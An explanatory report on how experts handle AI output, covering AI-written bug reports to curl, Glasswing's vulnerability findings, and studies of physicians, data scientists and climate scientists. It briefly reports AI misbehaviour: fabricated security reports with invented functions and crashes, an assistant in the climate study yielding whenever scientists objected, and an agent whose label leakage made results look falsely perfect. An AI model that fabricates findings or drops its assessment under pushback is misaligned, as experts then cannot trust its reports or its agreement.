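A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. A crash in a download program harms nobody else if it happens only when the program's own user types a very long command, but it is a vulnerability if a malicious website can cause it on the computer of anyone who downloads a file from the site. To tell whether a bug is a vulnerability, a person needs to know how people use the program and which inputs a stranger can control.

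AI models have become very good at finding bugs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Much of the expert's work has therefore moved from finding flaws to deciding which ones matter.

#### Reports to curl

The best-known case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that Daniel Stenberg maintains with a small team. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). From 2019 the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities, and language models made it easy to send in reports that looked professional but were worthless. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one of them. The function named as the cause didn't exist,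 the crash never happened and the debugging session was made up.

A false AI-generated security report takes a minute to generate and far longer to dismiss. Stenberg explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that several members of curl's seven-person security team usually assess each report, which can take hours or days. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a news story that Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

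Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says the bad reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, and reports are now typically accurate, though much too long. They often come with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be hard for the reporter, but now takes "a prompt or two". All of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI.

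Better reports have made the team's work harder. In September 2025 curl received three or four a week. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), and for several days in October it received about ten a day, according to his newsletter of 24 October 2026. If each took only two hours, ten reports would mean 20 hours of work a day. The team can quickly dismiss an invented crash after trying to reproduce it, but with a real one it must decide whether the crash is a vulnerability and how serious it is. According to Stenberg's slides, fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

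In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) gives the curl team's verdicts on them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict of the curl team | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, in code that people have searched for flaws for decades. But it was right only five times when it called the problem a vulnerability. The curl team recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains part of the difference. Stenberg says human reporters are also bad at telling vulnerabilities from other problems.

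The completely wrong report described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who knew the code less well might have accepted it. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the batch arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

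In response, the curl team has required reporters since 26 October to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). The project also limits each contributor to two open proposals for changes at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors can't explain their proposals because they don't understand what their agents wrote.

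#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The same bottleneck appears on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos models. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects and a list of individual findings.

| As of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
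| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

People have reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the rate. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reported findings directly, without a check by an outside firm.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck draws a harsh conclusion from the ledger, in which he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine). The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

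*Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, compares this analysis with Anthropic's own figures. It explains that 217 counts only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without answering the report. By the larger count, maintainers have patched about one reported flaw in eight. KIberblick thinks the analysis has a sharp tone because VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

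Even the larger count may understate Glasswing's usefulness. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the public ledger between 8 September and 2 November, which gave many maintainers little time to act. The ledger also leaves out what Glasswing's corporate partners find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

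VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the rest were harmless, because the point of finding a flaw early is to fix it before anyone exploits it. The growth in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, is a stronger criticism. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits for review, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw first.

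Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its security firms reviewed were valid, while 45 reports to curl yielded five vulnerabilities. Most of the difference comes from the definition of "valid". The firms count a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if the maintainers would never fix it because no attacker could plausibly reach it. By a similar standard, 91% of the curl reports were valid. The firms also concentrate on the more serious findings, whereas nearly all of those sent to curl had a low rating from the start.

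Models' severity ratings also differ from maintainers' ratings. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat almost every finding as urgent and struggle to decide what to fix first.

Anthropic's scanning service, launched in October, lets maintainers receive findings before anyone has reviewed them. Maintainers learn of flaws sooner, but they have to sort the findings themselves. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, though a project that reports so few can choose them more carefully and adds less to their workload.

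## Judgement that depends on domain knowledge

No test can settle whether a bug in curl counts as a vulnerability, and the usual advice reserves such decisions for experts.

A judgement that depends on domain knowledge usually combines several decisions, and an assistant may be good at some of them and bad at others. Suppose a company is losing staff and wants an analysis. Somebody has to choose the question, since predicting who will resign and finding out what would make people stay need different data. Somebody also has to decide what evidence is valid and allow for unwritten context, such as a rumour that an office will close. If the company acts on the analysis and it is wrong, somebody has to take responsibility.

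An assistant may be unsuitable for any of these decisions because it lacks ability or information, or because nobody can easily check its answer. New models keep gaining ability, and an expert can often supply missing information. But without an easy way to check the answer, the expert can't tell whether it is good, even if the model is excellent.

### Choosing the question

In *Adventures in using AI to write papers*, Wheeler (2026), a criminologist who has left academia, describes choosing the research questions and delegating nearly everything else. AI tools wrote several papers on ideas Wheeler had left unwritten for years. One paper, on how to make a prediction tool's false alarms equally common in different groups, took about an hour, including writing a detailed first prompt, reviewing the output and making a few corrections. Wheeler expects that criminology journals would publish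 all the papers after at least 20 more hours of rewriting.

Wheeler doubts that AI could have come up with interesting ideas, but the experiment didn't test this, because every idea was Wheeler's own. A better-supported obstacle is that ideas can't be checked quickly. Anyone can rerun an analysis in minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking, and until then an excellent suggestion is hard to tell from a merely plausible one.

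Experts can still ask an AI for fifty suggestions and choose one themselves, but the list may influence what they think of next. A data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues said, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it", and preferred to explore the data first to build a mental map that leads to new ideas.

### Deciding what counts as evidence

Ma and colleagues studied a decision about evidence using an employee-attrition task from a real hiring test for data scientists, in which candidates had several days and no AI. The 20 participants, who worked at a large technology company as data scientists, designers, product managers or software engineers, had 30 minutes and a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to recommend a method, run it, show example predictions and discuss how the prototype could become a product. The brief stated that the data didn't record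 which employees had left.

The researchers scored each notebook separately for completeness, which meant having the required parts, and for validity. A valid notebook dealt openly with the missing record, used a reasonable substitute and avoided circular reasoning. The researchers also asked participants how their own model worked. They classed eight people as experts and twelve as novices, based on how participants rated their own data-science experience.

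#### How label leakage works

The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. Label leakage happens when the information the model uses for the prediction already contains the label.

In an invented example, a company has data on its 100 employees, including the hours each spends in meetings. The data don't show who left, so an agent labels anyone with under five hours of meetings a week as a leaver, which gives 20 leavers. It then trains a model to predict this label from data that include meeting hours. The model learns the five-hour rule and predicts the label correctly for all 100 people.

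Suppose the company later finds its personnel records, which show that 15 people left, only four of whom were among the 20. The model was right about those four and about 69 people who had no label and stayed. Its real accuracy is 73%, lower than the 85% it would have scored by predicting that nobody would leave. The perfect score measured only how well the model had recovered the agent's rule.

A better substitute would be based on different information from the predictors. If the data covered a full year, the agent could label people whose activity stopped in the second half and predict that label from their behaviour in the first. Some of them might be on parental leave, but the score would at least measure a real prediction.

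All three obstacles are present here. The agent could not, or at least did not routinely, keep the label separate from the predictors. It also lacked the personnel records, and without them no accuracy score could show how bad the substitute was. A newer model might avoid the leak, but someone would still have to decide whether a drop in activity is a fair sign of leaving.

#### Why most of the models leaked

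Label leakage affected 11 of the 20 notebooks, or 11 of the 15 that contained a trained model. None of the 11 participants noticed it.

The agent produced the leak by default, so participants who accepted its plan usually got it too. The finished notebook ran without errors. The model's high accuracy was a clue, since workplace activity is unlikely to predict resignations so well, but only someone with experience of such models would find it suspicious.

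Expertise helped little, as four of the six experts who trained a model had the leak, compared with seven of the nine novices. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the leak, and both were data scientists. Two others had agents check the work, but neither check found it. The researchers' grading software, which used a language model to suggest scores, had the same weakness. Human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the item about leakage.

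#### What the experts did differently

Participants planned the work in three ways, with very different results.

| How participants planned | People | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the brief into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

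The experts who explored first wanted to see the data for themselves before trusting the agent's description. Four of them also steered the method by hand and criticised the result in detail, which no novice did. On average, experts could answer 51% of the questions about their own work, and novices 22%.

Because of this care, the experts left most of the assignment unfinished. Only two of the eight produced a working analysis with example output, compared with half of the novices. One data scientist answered every question about the model correctly but completed only an eighth of the notebook. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but could not answer any of the questions.

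The experts had in effect put in part of the checking effort, *c*, in advance, which left little time for anything else within the 30-minute limit. With the several days that job applicants had, the same habits might have produced work that was both complete and sound. Average validity was 59% for experts and 50% for novices, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 20, and the researchers present their findings as ideas for larger studies.

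The study gives stronger evidence that expertise doesn't help people who don't use it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them gave the whole job to three subagents (agents started by the main agent) and ran out of time before reviewing the result. The expert told the researchers that checking thousands of lines of code was not part of their normal work either.

#### Consultants and climate scientists

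In 2023, an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar problem among management consultants. They gave the consultants a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. GPT-4 did well on other tasks in the experiment that looked no easier, and the researchers called this uneven boundary between what it could and couldn't do well the "jagged technological frontier". Models have improved enormously since then, so this particular case is out of date, but users still can't tell from a task's appearance whether a model will do it well.

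In the climate assessment by Buck and colleagues, 13 scientists did most of the judging themselves. Google's assistant drafted an outline and then each section, and the scientists spent their time revising these drafts through 104 versions in late 2025. They kept most of what the assistant had written, but they contributed 58% of the final report's content.

| Section | Assistant's draft | Scientists' version | Time logged |
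|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 501 words | 526 words | 0.5 hours |
| Physical basis of the currents | 410 words | 1,400 words | 3.5 hours |
| Evidence for variability and slowdown | 675 words | 2,376 words | 14.8 hours |
| Debate about tipping points | 606 words | 1,662 words | 4.5 hours |

The introduction needed almost no work. The section on the conflicting evidence about whether the currents are slowing down took 44% of all the time the scientists spent revising sections. The assistant occasionally had trouble combining numerical results or missed caveats. It also sometimes gave in when scientists disagreed with it, which is especially harmful in this kind of work. If an assistant changes its assessment whenever an expert objects, its agreement is no evidence that the expert is right.

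The whole report took about 46 hours, and the scientists estimated that a comparable one would normally take 100 to 200, which would make them two to four times as fast. However, 38% of those surveyed put the speed-up at seven times or more. The speed-up is uncertain because nobody wrote the same report without AI for comparison and the scientists are among the paper's authors. The time logs are better evidence, but they leave out work done outside the tool.

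#### Separating the search from the verdict

Some research teams try to delegate the search for evidence to AI and decide for themselves what it means. Each year, Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, rates how far 198 countries and territories restrict religion. Five trained coders spend about four months on this, using constitutions, government publications and human rights reports to answer more than 30 questions about each country.

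*Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Bestvater, 2026) explains that the coders first collect everything relevant to a law or event and then decide how to classify it. The search takes most of their time, so Pew designed two experiments around it. In one, Google's NotebookLM searched the usual documents, and in the other, a LexisNexis tool searched news articles for sources the coders didn't have yet. People had already coded all the data by hand, so Pew could compare the tools' summaries with that coding. The coders also checked every citation.

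Few teams have such a yardstick, and without one an assistant's incomplete search can determine a person's judgement. Suppose the rules for a rating treat two mob attacks in a year as isolated incidents and three as a pattern. If a country had three and the assistant found only two, a coder who applies the rules correctly will still give the wrong rating.

### Physicians and written cases

The most thorough experiments on experts using chatbots for judgement come from medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. Physicians who could use GPT-4 and their usual reference works had a median score of 76%, and those with only the reference works had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

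*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the researchers suggested several reasons why a good AI adviser helped physicians so little. These included poor prompts and physicians dismissing advice that contradicted their first impression, but the researchers tested none of them. Incomplete prompts seem an unlikely reason, because *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* found that, in chats from two randomised trials, physicians who pasted in the entire case scored no higher than those who typed short queries.

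Results were better when physicians had to decide on treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in a second trial by the same team, 92 physicians assessed five such cases, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. According to Stanford (2025), senior author Jonathan Chen had said for years that a human and a computer together would beat either alone, but after the trials he thought researchers should reconsider which tasks to combine them on.

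Beginners gain far more from AI assistants than experts do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with ChatGPT and 32.4% without it. The students with ChatGPT also did better than ChatGPT alone.

Results from a wider range of tasks are less favourable. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. But on average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, particularly when the task was to make a decision.

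#### What a perfect second opinion could add

A more recent experiment lets us calculate how much physicians lose when they combine their own view with an assistant's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Combining the paper's counts gives the following results for the 736 decisions.

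| Whose answer | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing the assistant's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Assistant alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| At least one of the two | 692 | 94.0% |

The assistant made the physicians much more accurate, but they would have done even better by always accepting its answer. If they had always known whether to trust their own answer or the assistant's, they would have reached 94% accuracy. The sources the assistant cited helped them correct their own mistakes but also misled them. When the assistant was wrong and a source seemed to support it, the physicians kept only eight of their 23 initially correct answers.

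The bottom row depends on how often the physicians and the assistant are wrong about the same question. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would both have been wrong about 27 times. They were both wrong 44 times, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this overlap as the deciding condition for using a chatbot as a second reader. A hospital that knows only how accurate its physicians and its assistant are can't tell how many errors the pair will miss.

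The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses made physicians clearly more accurate than no advice, although advice helped when the researchers combined the results for all forms.

#### Real patients

Written cases don't fully test a physician's judgement about which symptoms matter, because whoever wrote the case has already chosen which ones to include. A father may tell a chatbot about his toddler's fever but not the rash, which a physician would see. Doing better than physicians on written cases doesn't show that a model could replace a physician who sees the patient.

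Evidence from real patients has begun to fill this gap. In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, Parsons, a physician who argues that doctors are still better, describes an April 2026 study of OpenAI's o1, which is far from the newest model. It was right in 78% of complex published cases and outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing actual emergency-room patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of a chatbot-like adviser in ordinary care, held at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly gave about half of them an assistant that commented on their notes as they wrote. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers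 adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but chance could explain either result.

Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a serious alert, and rated its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of the cases, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about it unjustified. Clinicians with the assistant also wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

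Better decisions may still have helped some patients without changing the main result, since nearly all patients recovered anyway. The researchers estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. Patients' health is the best check on medical judgement, but detecting an effect on it can require a very large trial.

Cancer screening has a clearer outcome, because follow-up shows which women had cancer. Gommers and colleagues published a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who worked with image-reading software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%, and the software caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% rarer in the AI group, though this could be due to chance. In interim results, the software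 had also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The software only reads mammograms, so the result is little evidence about general-purpose assistants, but it does show that trained specialists can read images better with software.

### Context that nobody has written down

A mammogram contains most of what a radiologist needs, but much office work depends on things people know but have never written down. For example, a manager might ask for "a short summary for the board" and expect the analyst to remember that one board member hates pie charts and that the last summary caused an argument about costs.

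Benchmarks usually leave this context out. In GDPval, each task comes with a brief and the files it needs. Professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the original test, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, the best score was just over 70%.

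The comparison was not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used long dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Reviewers who recognised AI output could have rated it lower or higher for that reason. A larger problem is that whoever writes a brief has already done part of the expert's job by deciding what the task is and which files matter.

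Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, in which finding the context is part of the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, using the standards they expect of colleagues. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee.

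A score of 65% on Epoch's tasks can't be compared directly with 70% on GDPval, because Epoch's score is the share of requirements the work met and GDPval's is how often the work was as good as a person's. Epoch's staff may also be strict when they judge models that might do their jobs. But the results fit the idea that models do worse when they have to find out for themselves what a task requires.

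Some of this missing information is easy to supply, and whether it is worth supplying depends on how often the expert can reuse it. Suppose an analyst can write a board summary in 60 minutes, but needs 40 minutes to explain the board's preferences to an assistant and 25 to check the result. Using the assistant for a single summary takes five minutes longer. If the same explanation serves ten summaries, it averages four minutes for each, and the assistant saves an average of 31 minutes per summary. Reusable notes can therefore turn work that seemed to need judgement into routine work. They are less useful for knowledge that experts use without being aware of it, since experts won't think to include it.

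### Verdicts in peer review

Many scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT for peer review. A reviewer judges how strong the evidence is, whether the question was worth asking, and whether the result is new enough to publish.

A reviewer can check an AI assistant's objection that a paper has no control group by looking for one, but can't look up whether a recommendation to reject the paper is right. The experiments on AI feedback at the ICLR conference and on papers from *Nature* journals, described in the section on editing, measured criticisms, so they don't directly support letting a model decide which papers to publish.

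Comparing AI verdicts with past decisions doesn't settle the question either. ICLR accepted roughly 31% of the papers in that experiment, so a program that rejected everything would agree with the conference about 69% of the time. An AI reviewer that agreed 75% of the time would be only slightly better. Scoring an AI by agreement also rewards it for copying human mistakes. Experts disagree with each other too, as the maintainers in METR's study did about patches that their own projects had already accepted.

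The strongest practical argument for AI verdicts is reviewers' workload. Editors of criminology journals have told Wheeler that submissions have roughly doubled in a year, and Wheeler expects they may double again. If AI lets researchers write a paper in an hour, reviewers who take half a day to assess it will fall behind, and a tired reviewer may judge worse than a model. A journal could reasonably use a model to sort submissions, as long as editors read a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate how many good papers it rejects.

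One objection to using a model to review papers applies even if it judges as well as the average reviewer. Human reviewers make different mistakes, so an author whose sound but unusual paper is rejected by one journal can try another. If each journal independently has a one-in-two chance of wrongly rejecting such a paper, three journals will all reject it only one time in eight. If all three rely on the same model and it rates the method poorly, all three will reject the paper. Authors can also run that model on their own drafts and revise until it rates them highly, which improves the papers only as far as the model's criteria match good science.

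### Accepting responsibility

Responsibility depends less on a model's ability than other parts of judgement do, because clients and courts hold a person or organisation accountable. Judges sanctioned the lawyers who submitted cases invented by ChatGPT, regardless of what the chatbot had told them. Several participants in the study by Ma and colleagues also felt responsible for their work. One would not have relied on a single prompt for a result to present to leadership, and another looked up unfamiliar points in order to "own my work output".

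People can formally accept responsibility without being able to exercise it. The two designers who understood nothing about their complete notebooks could have signed them, but couldn't have answered a manager's first question about them. Responsibility protects the people who rely on a result only if it makes somebody check the result, or make up for the harm if it is wrong.

People can be responsible for decisions they don't make themselves. Hospitals are responsible for the results of their blood-testing machines, although no doctor repeats the measurements by hand. They can accept this responsibility because they know how often the machines are wrong. For most judgements by AI assistants, nobody yet knows the error rate on the cases that matter, so an expert who approves one accepts a risk of unknown size.

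Some work needs people for a different reason. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, and that real people answer its surveys. A model might predict their answers accurately, but a survey is meant to report what people actually said.

### Whether judgement stays with experts

Buck and colleagues conclude that human expertise must remain central to scientific assessment, where no experiment can settle the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan support part of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

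Mathematics is the best example of what models can do when results can be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems with checkable answers. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. People who judged its ability by what AI could do in 2024 would have said such work required expert insight.

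Verifiable work is also the easiest to train models on, because a program can score millions of attempts and the model learns from the scores. Experts would have to grade attempts at a climate assessment by hand, slowly, and would not always agree. This helps to explain the gap and suggests that it won't close by itself. Checkability isn't the only factor, though. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which also has automatic tests.

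If nobody can verify a judgement, it is hard to show that the expert's version is better than the model's. Physicians seemed the obvious standard for diagnosis until researchers scored them and a chatbot on the same cases. Experts who say that only they can weigh evidence in their field may be right, but their confidence alone is weak support for that claim.

Researchers can sometimes verify judgements by testing the person or software that makes them instead of checking each decision. The Swedish trial needed 106,000 women and years of follow-up, but a clinic that uses the same software on similar patients doesn't have to repeat it. This approach requires many similar cases and an outcome that eventually becomes known. Screening for breast cancer meets both conditions. Hiring partly does, since a company learns how its new employees perform but never how the rejected applicants would have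 performed. Judging the stability of the Atlantic currents meets neither, because there is only one Atlantic and the outcome may not be known for decades.

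## How experts check AI output and what they miss

An expert can check the work behind a judgement, such as the code, the figures and the steps of the argument, even when no outcome will ever show whether the judgement was right. Each way of checking can catch some faults but not others, and experts tend to choose the quickest.

### What each check can catch

Suppose a surgeon wants to know whether the complication rate among 500 patients depends on where they live. One table lists the operations and another lists the patients' addresses, and an assistant writes a script that joins them. Fifty patients have moved house and appear twice in the address table, so the joined table has 550 rows. The true complication rate is 10%, or 50 patients, but 20 of those patients had moved. The script counts them twice and reports 70 complications among 550 patients, or 12.7%.

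Joining a table with repeated entries causes no error message, so running the script doesn't reveal the problem. A successful run rules out crashes and calls to functions that don't exist, but not wrong answers.

Inspecting the result helps only if the surgeon looks at the row count, because a rate of 12.7% is plausible but 550 rows for 500 patients cannot be right.

Reading the code line by line can catch a wrong formula or a reversed condition. Here it would probably miss the fault, because the line that joins the tables is correct when each patient has one address, and the code alone doesn't show that some patients have more.

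The surgeon could catch the fault by testing the script on three made-up patients and comparing its rate with one worked out by hand, but only if they thought to give one of the patients two addresses.

A colleague who maintains the address table might see the problem in seconds, while one who knows only the surgery would probably accept 12.7%.

Another AI model reviewing the script might flag the risk of duplicating rows when joining tables, since this is a common mistake, but it couldn't determine from the code alone whether a particular table contains duplicates. It may also miss the same faults as the model that wrote the script.

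In a formal proof, a computer program checks that every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. An attempt to prove that the joined table has one row per patient would fail until someone added the assumption that every patient has one address. The surgeon would then know to check that assumption.

### What the tool did and whether the result makes sense

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company check answers from Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT tool that writes and runs code. The tool had made an error in eight of the ten tasks.

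The analysts asked about the procedure (what the tool had done) and the data (whether the numbers made sense). In 41 of 52 checks, they started with the procedure, usually by reading the explanation or the code. Many turned to the data only after something had looked wrong.

In one task, the tool had to list the five best-rated Nivea products. It selected every product of the brand "Nivea" but missed those listed under "Nivea Men". The code looks sensible, so a reader would find the mistake only by looking through the product table. Another analyst noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, an error that can be spotted without any knowledge of code.

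Two analysts misjudged the tool's answers because they relied on its account of its procedure. One distrusted a results table, read the tool's explanation alongside the code and wrongly decided that the answer was more or less correct. The other looked through the original data, but used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and then found that it matched. The answer was likely to match even if it was wrong, because the expectation came partly from the tool. An analyst can avoid this by writing down an expectation, such as "500 rows", before reading the explanation.

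The participants knew that the answers might contain errors, and their practice task contained one. People in ordinary work get no such warning and probably notice fewer errors.

### What researchers say they do

In the summer of 2025, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked researchers who program to describe one recent task they did with an AI tool and how they decided the result was acceptable. They received 527 accounts, the same ones in which debugging was among the five most common uses. They could classify 506, and many described more than one check.

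| Way of checking | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a plot | 16.2% |
| Own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |
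| Doing the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asking another AI tool | 0.4% |

For debugging, running the code was the only check mentioned in 31 of 88 accounts. A fix that stops a crash by dropping patients with missing data would pass that check.

Some researchers were much more careful. One made two small data files with an obvious answer and ran the code on them, a test that would have caught the surgeon's fault if one of the invented patients had moved. Another researcher admitted to reading less of the code as it grew longer and more complicated.

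The shares are probably too low, because someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the numbers with what they expected. A quick look is sometimes enough, such as when the task is to change the colours in a chart. AI also did not create the shortage of tests, since only 28.7% of these researchers regularly used unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, in their programming generally.

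Nearly all the respondents worked in the United States, about 40% were student research assistants, and most used ChatGPT in a chat window. Agents now write and run tests themselves, so a survey today would probably find more testing. Researchers would then have to judge whether the agents had tested the right things.

#### Confidence in one's own check

The respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the tool's output on a scale of one to five. Their ratings were unrelated to which checks they described or how many. Someone who had only run the code was about as confident as someone who had read it and compared the output with a published result.

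Researchers tended to be more confident in their checks of the tool's output when they were more confident in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) or in doing the task alone (0.30). Each correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in confidence in the checks. Researchers with less than four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

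Eisty and colleagues suggest that trust may partly replace checking, but also that short written accounts may be too crude to reveal a real link between confidence and checking. The respondents had some sense of which tasks are hard to check, since they were less confident about debugging and more confident about plots. Still, a colleague's confidence in the code is little indication of how they checked it.

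Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, found a similar link between trust and effort. They collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used such tools at least once a week. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. They did so less often when they were confident in the AI and more often when they were confident in themselves. In describing their checks, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources, but only 23 mentioned following up the sources the AI had cited.

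The survey measured what people remembered and chose to report. More than 70% of the participants were under 35, all came from a website that pays people to take part in studies, and some confused less effort in general with less critical thinking. The result also doesn't show that trusting AI causes people to think less. Someone who uses an assistant to fix spelling may be right to trust it and to give its corrections little thought.

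Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool as much as its reliability on the task warrants. To tell whether people's reliance is calibrated, researchers have to know when the tool was wrong. Neither survey recorded this, but researchers can set up experiments where they do know.

### Automation bias among experts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion that one's own check would have rejected. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

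| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the software's suggestions were right. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced then rated more than half of the images incorrectly. A hospital that looked only at cases where the software was right would see little reason to employ senior radiologists instead of beginners.

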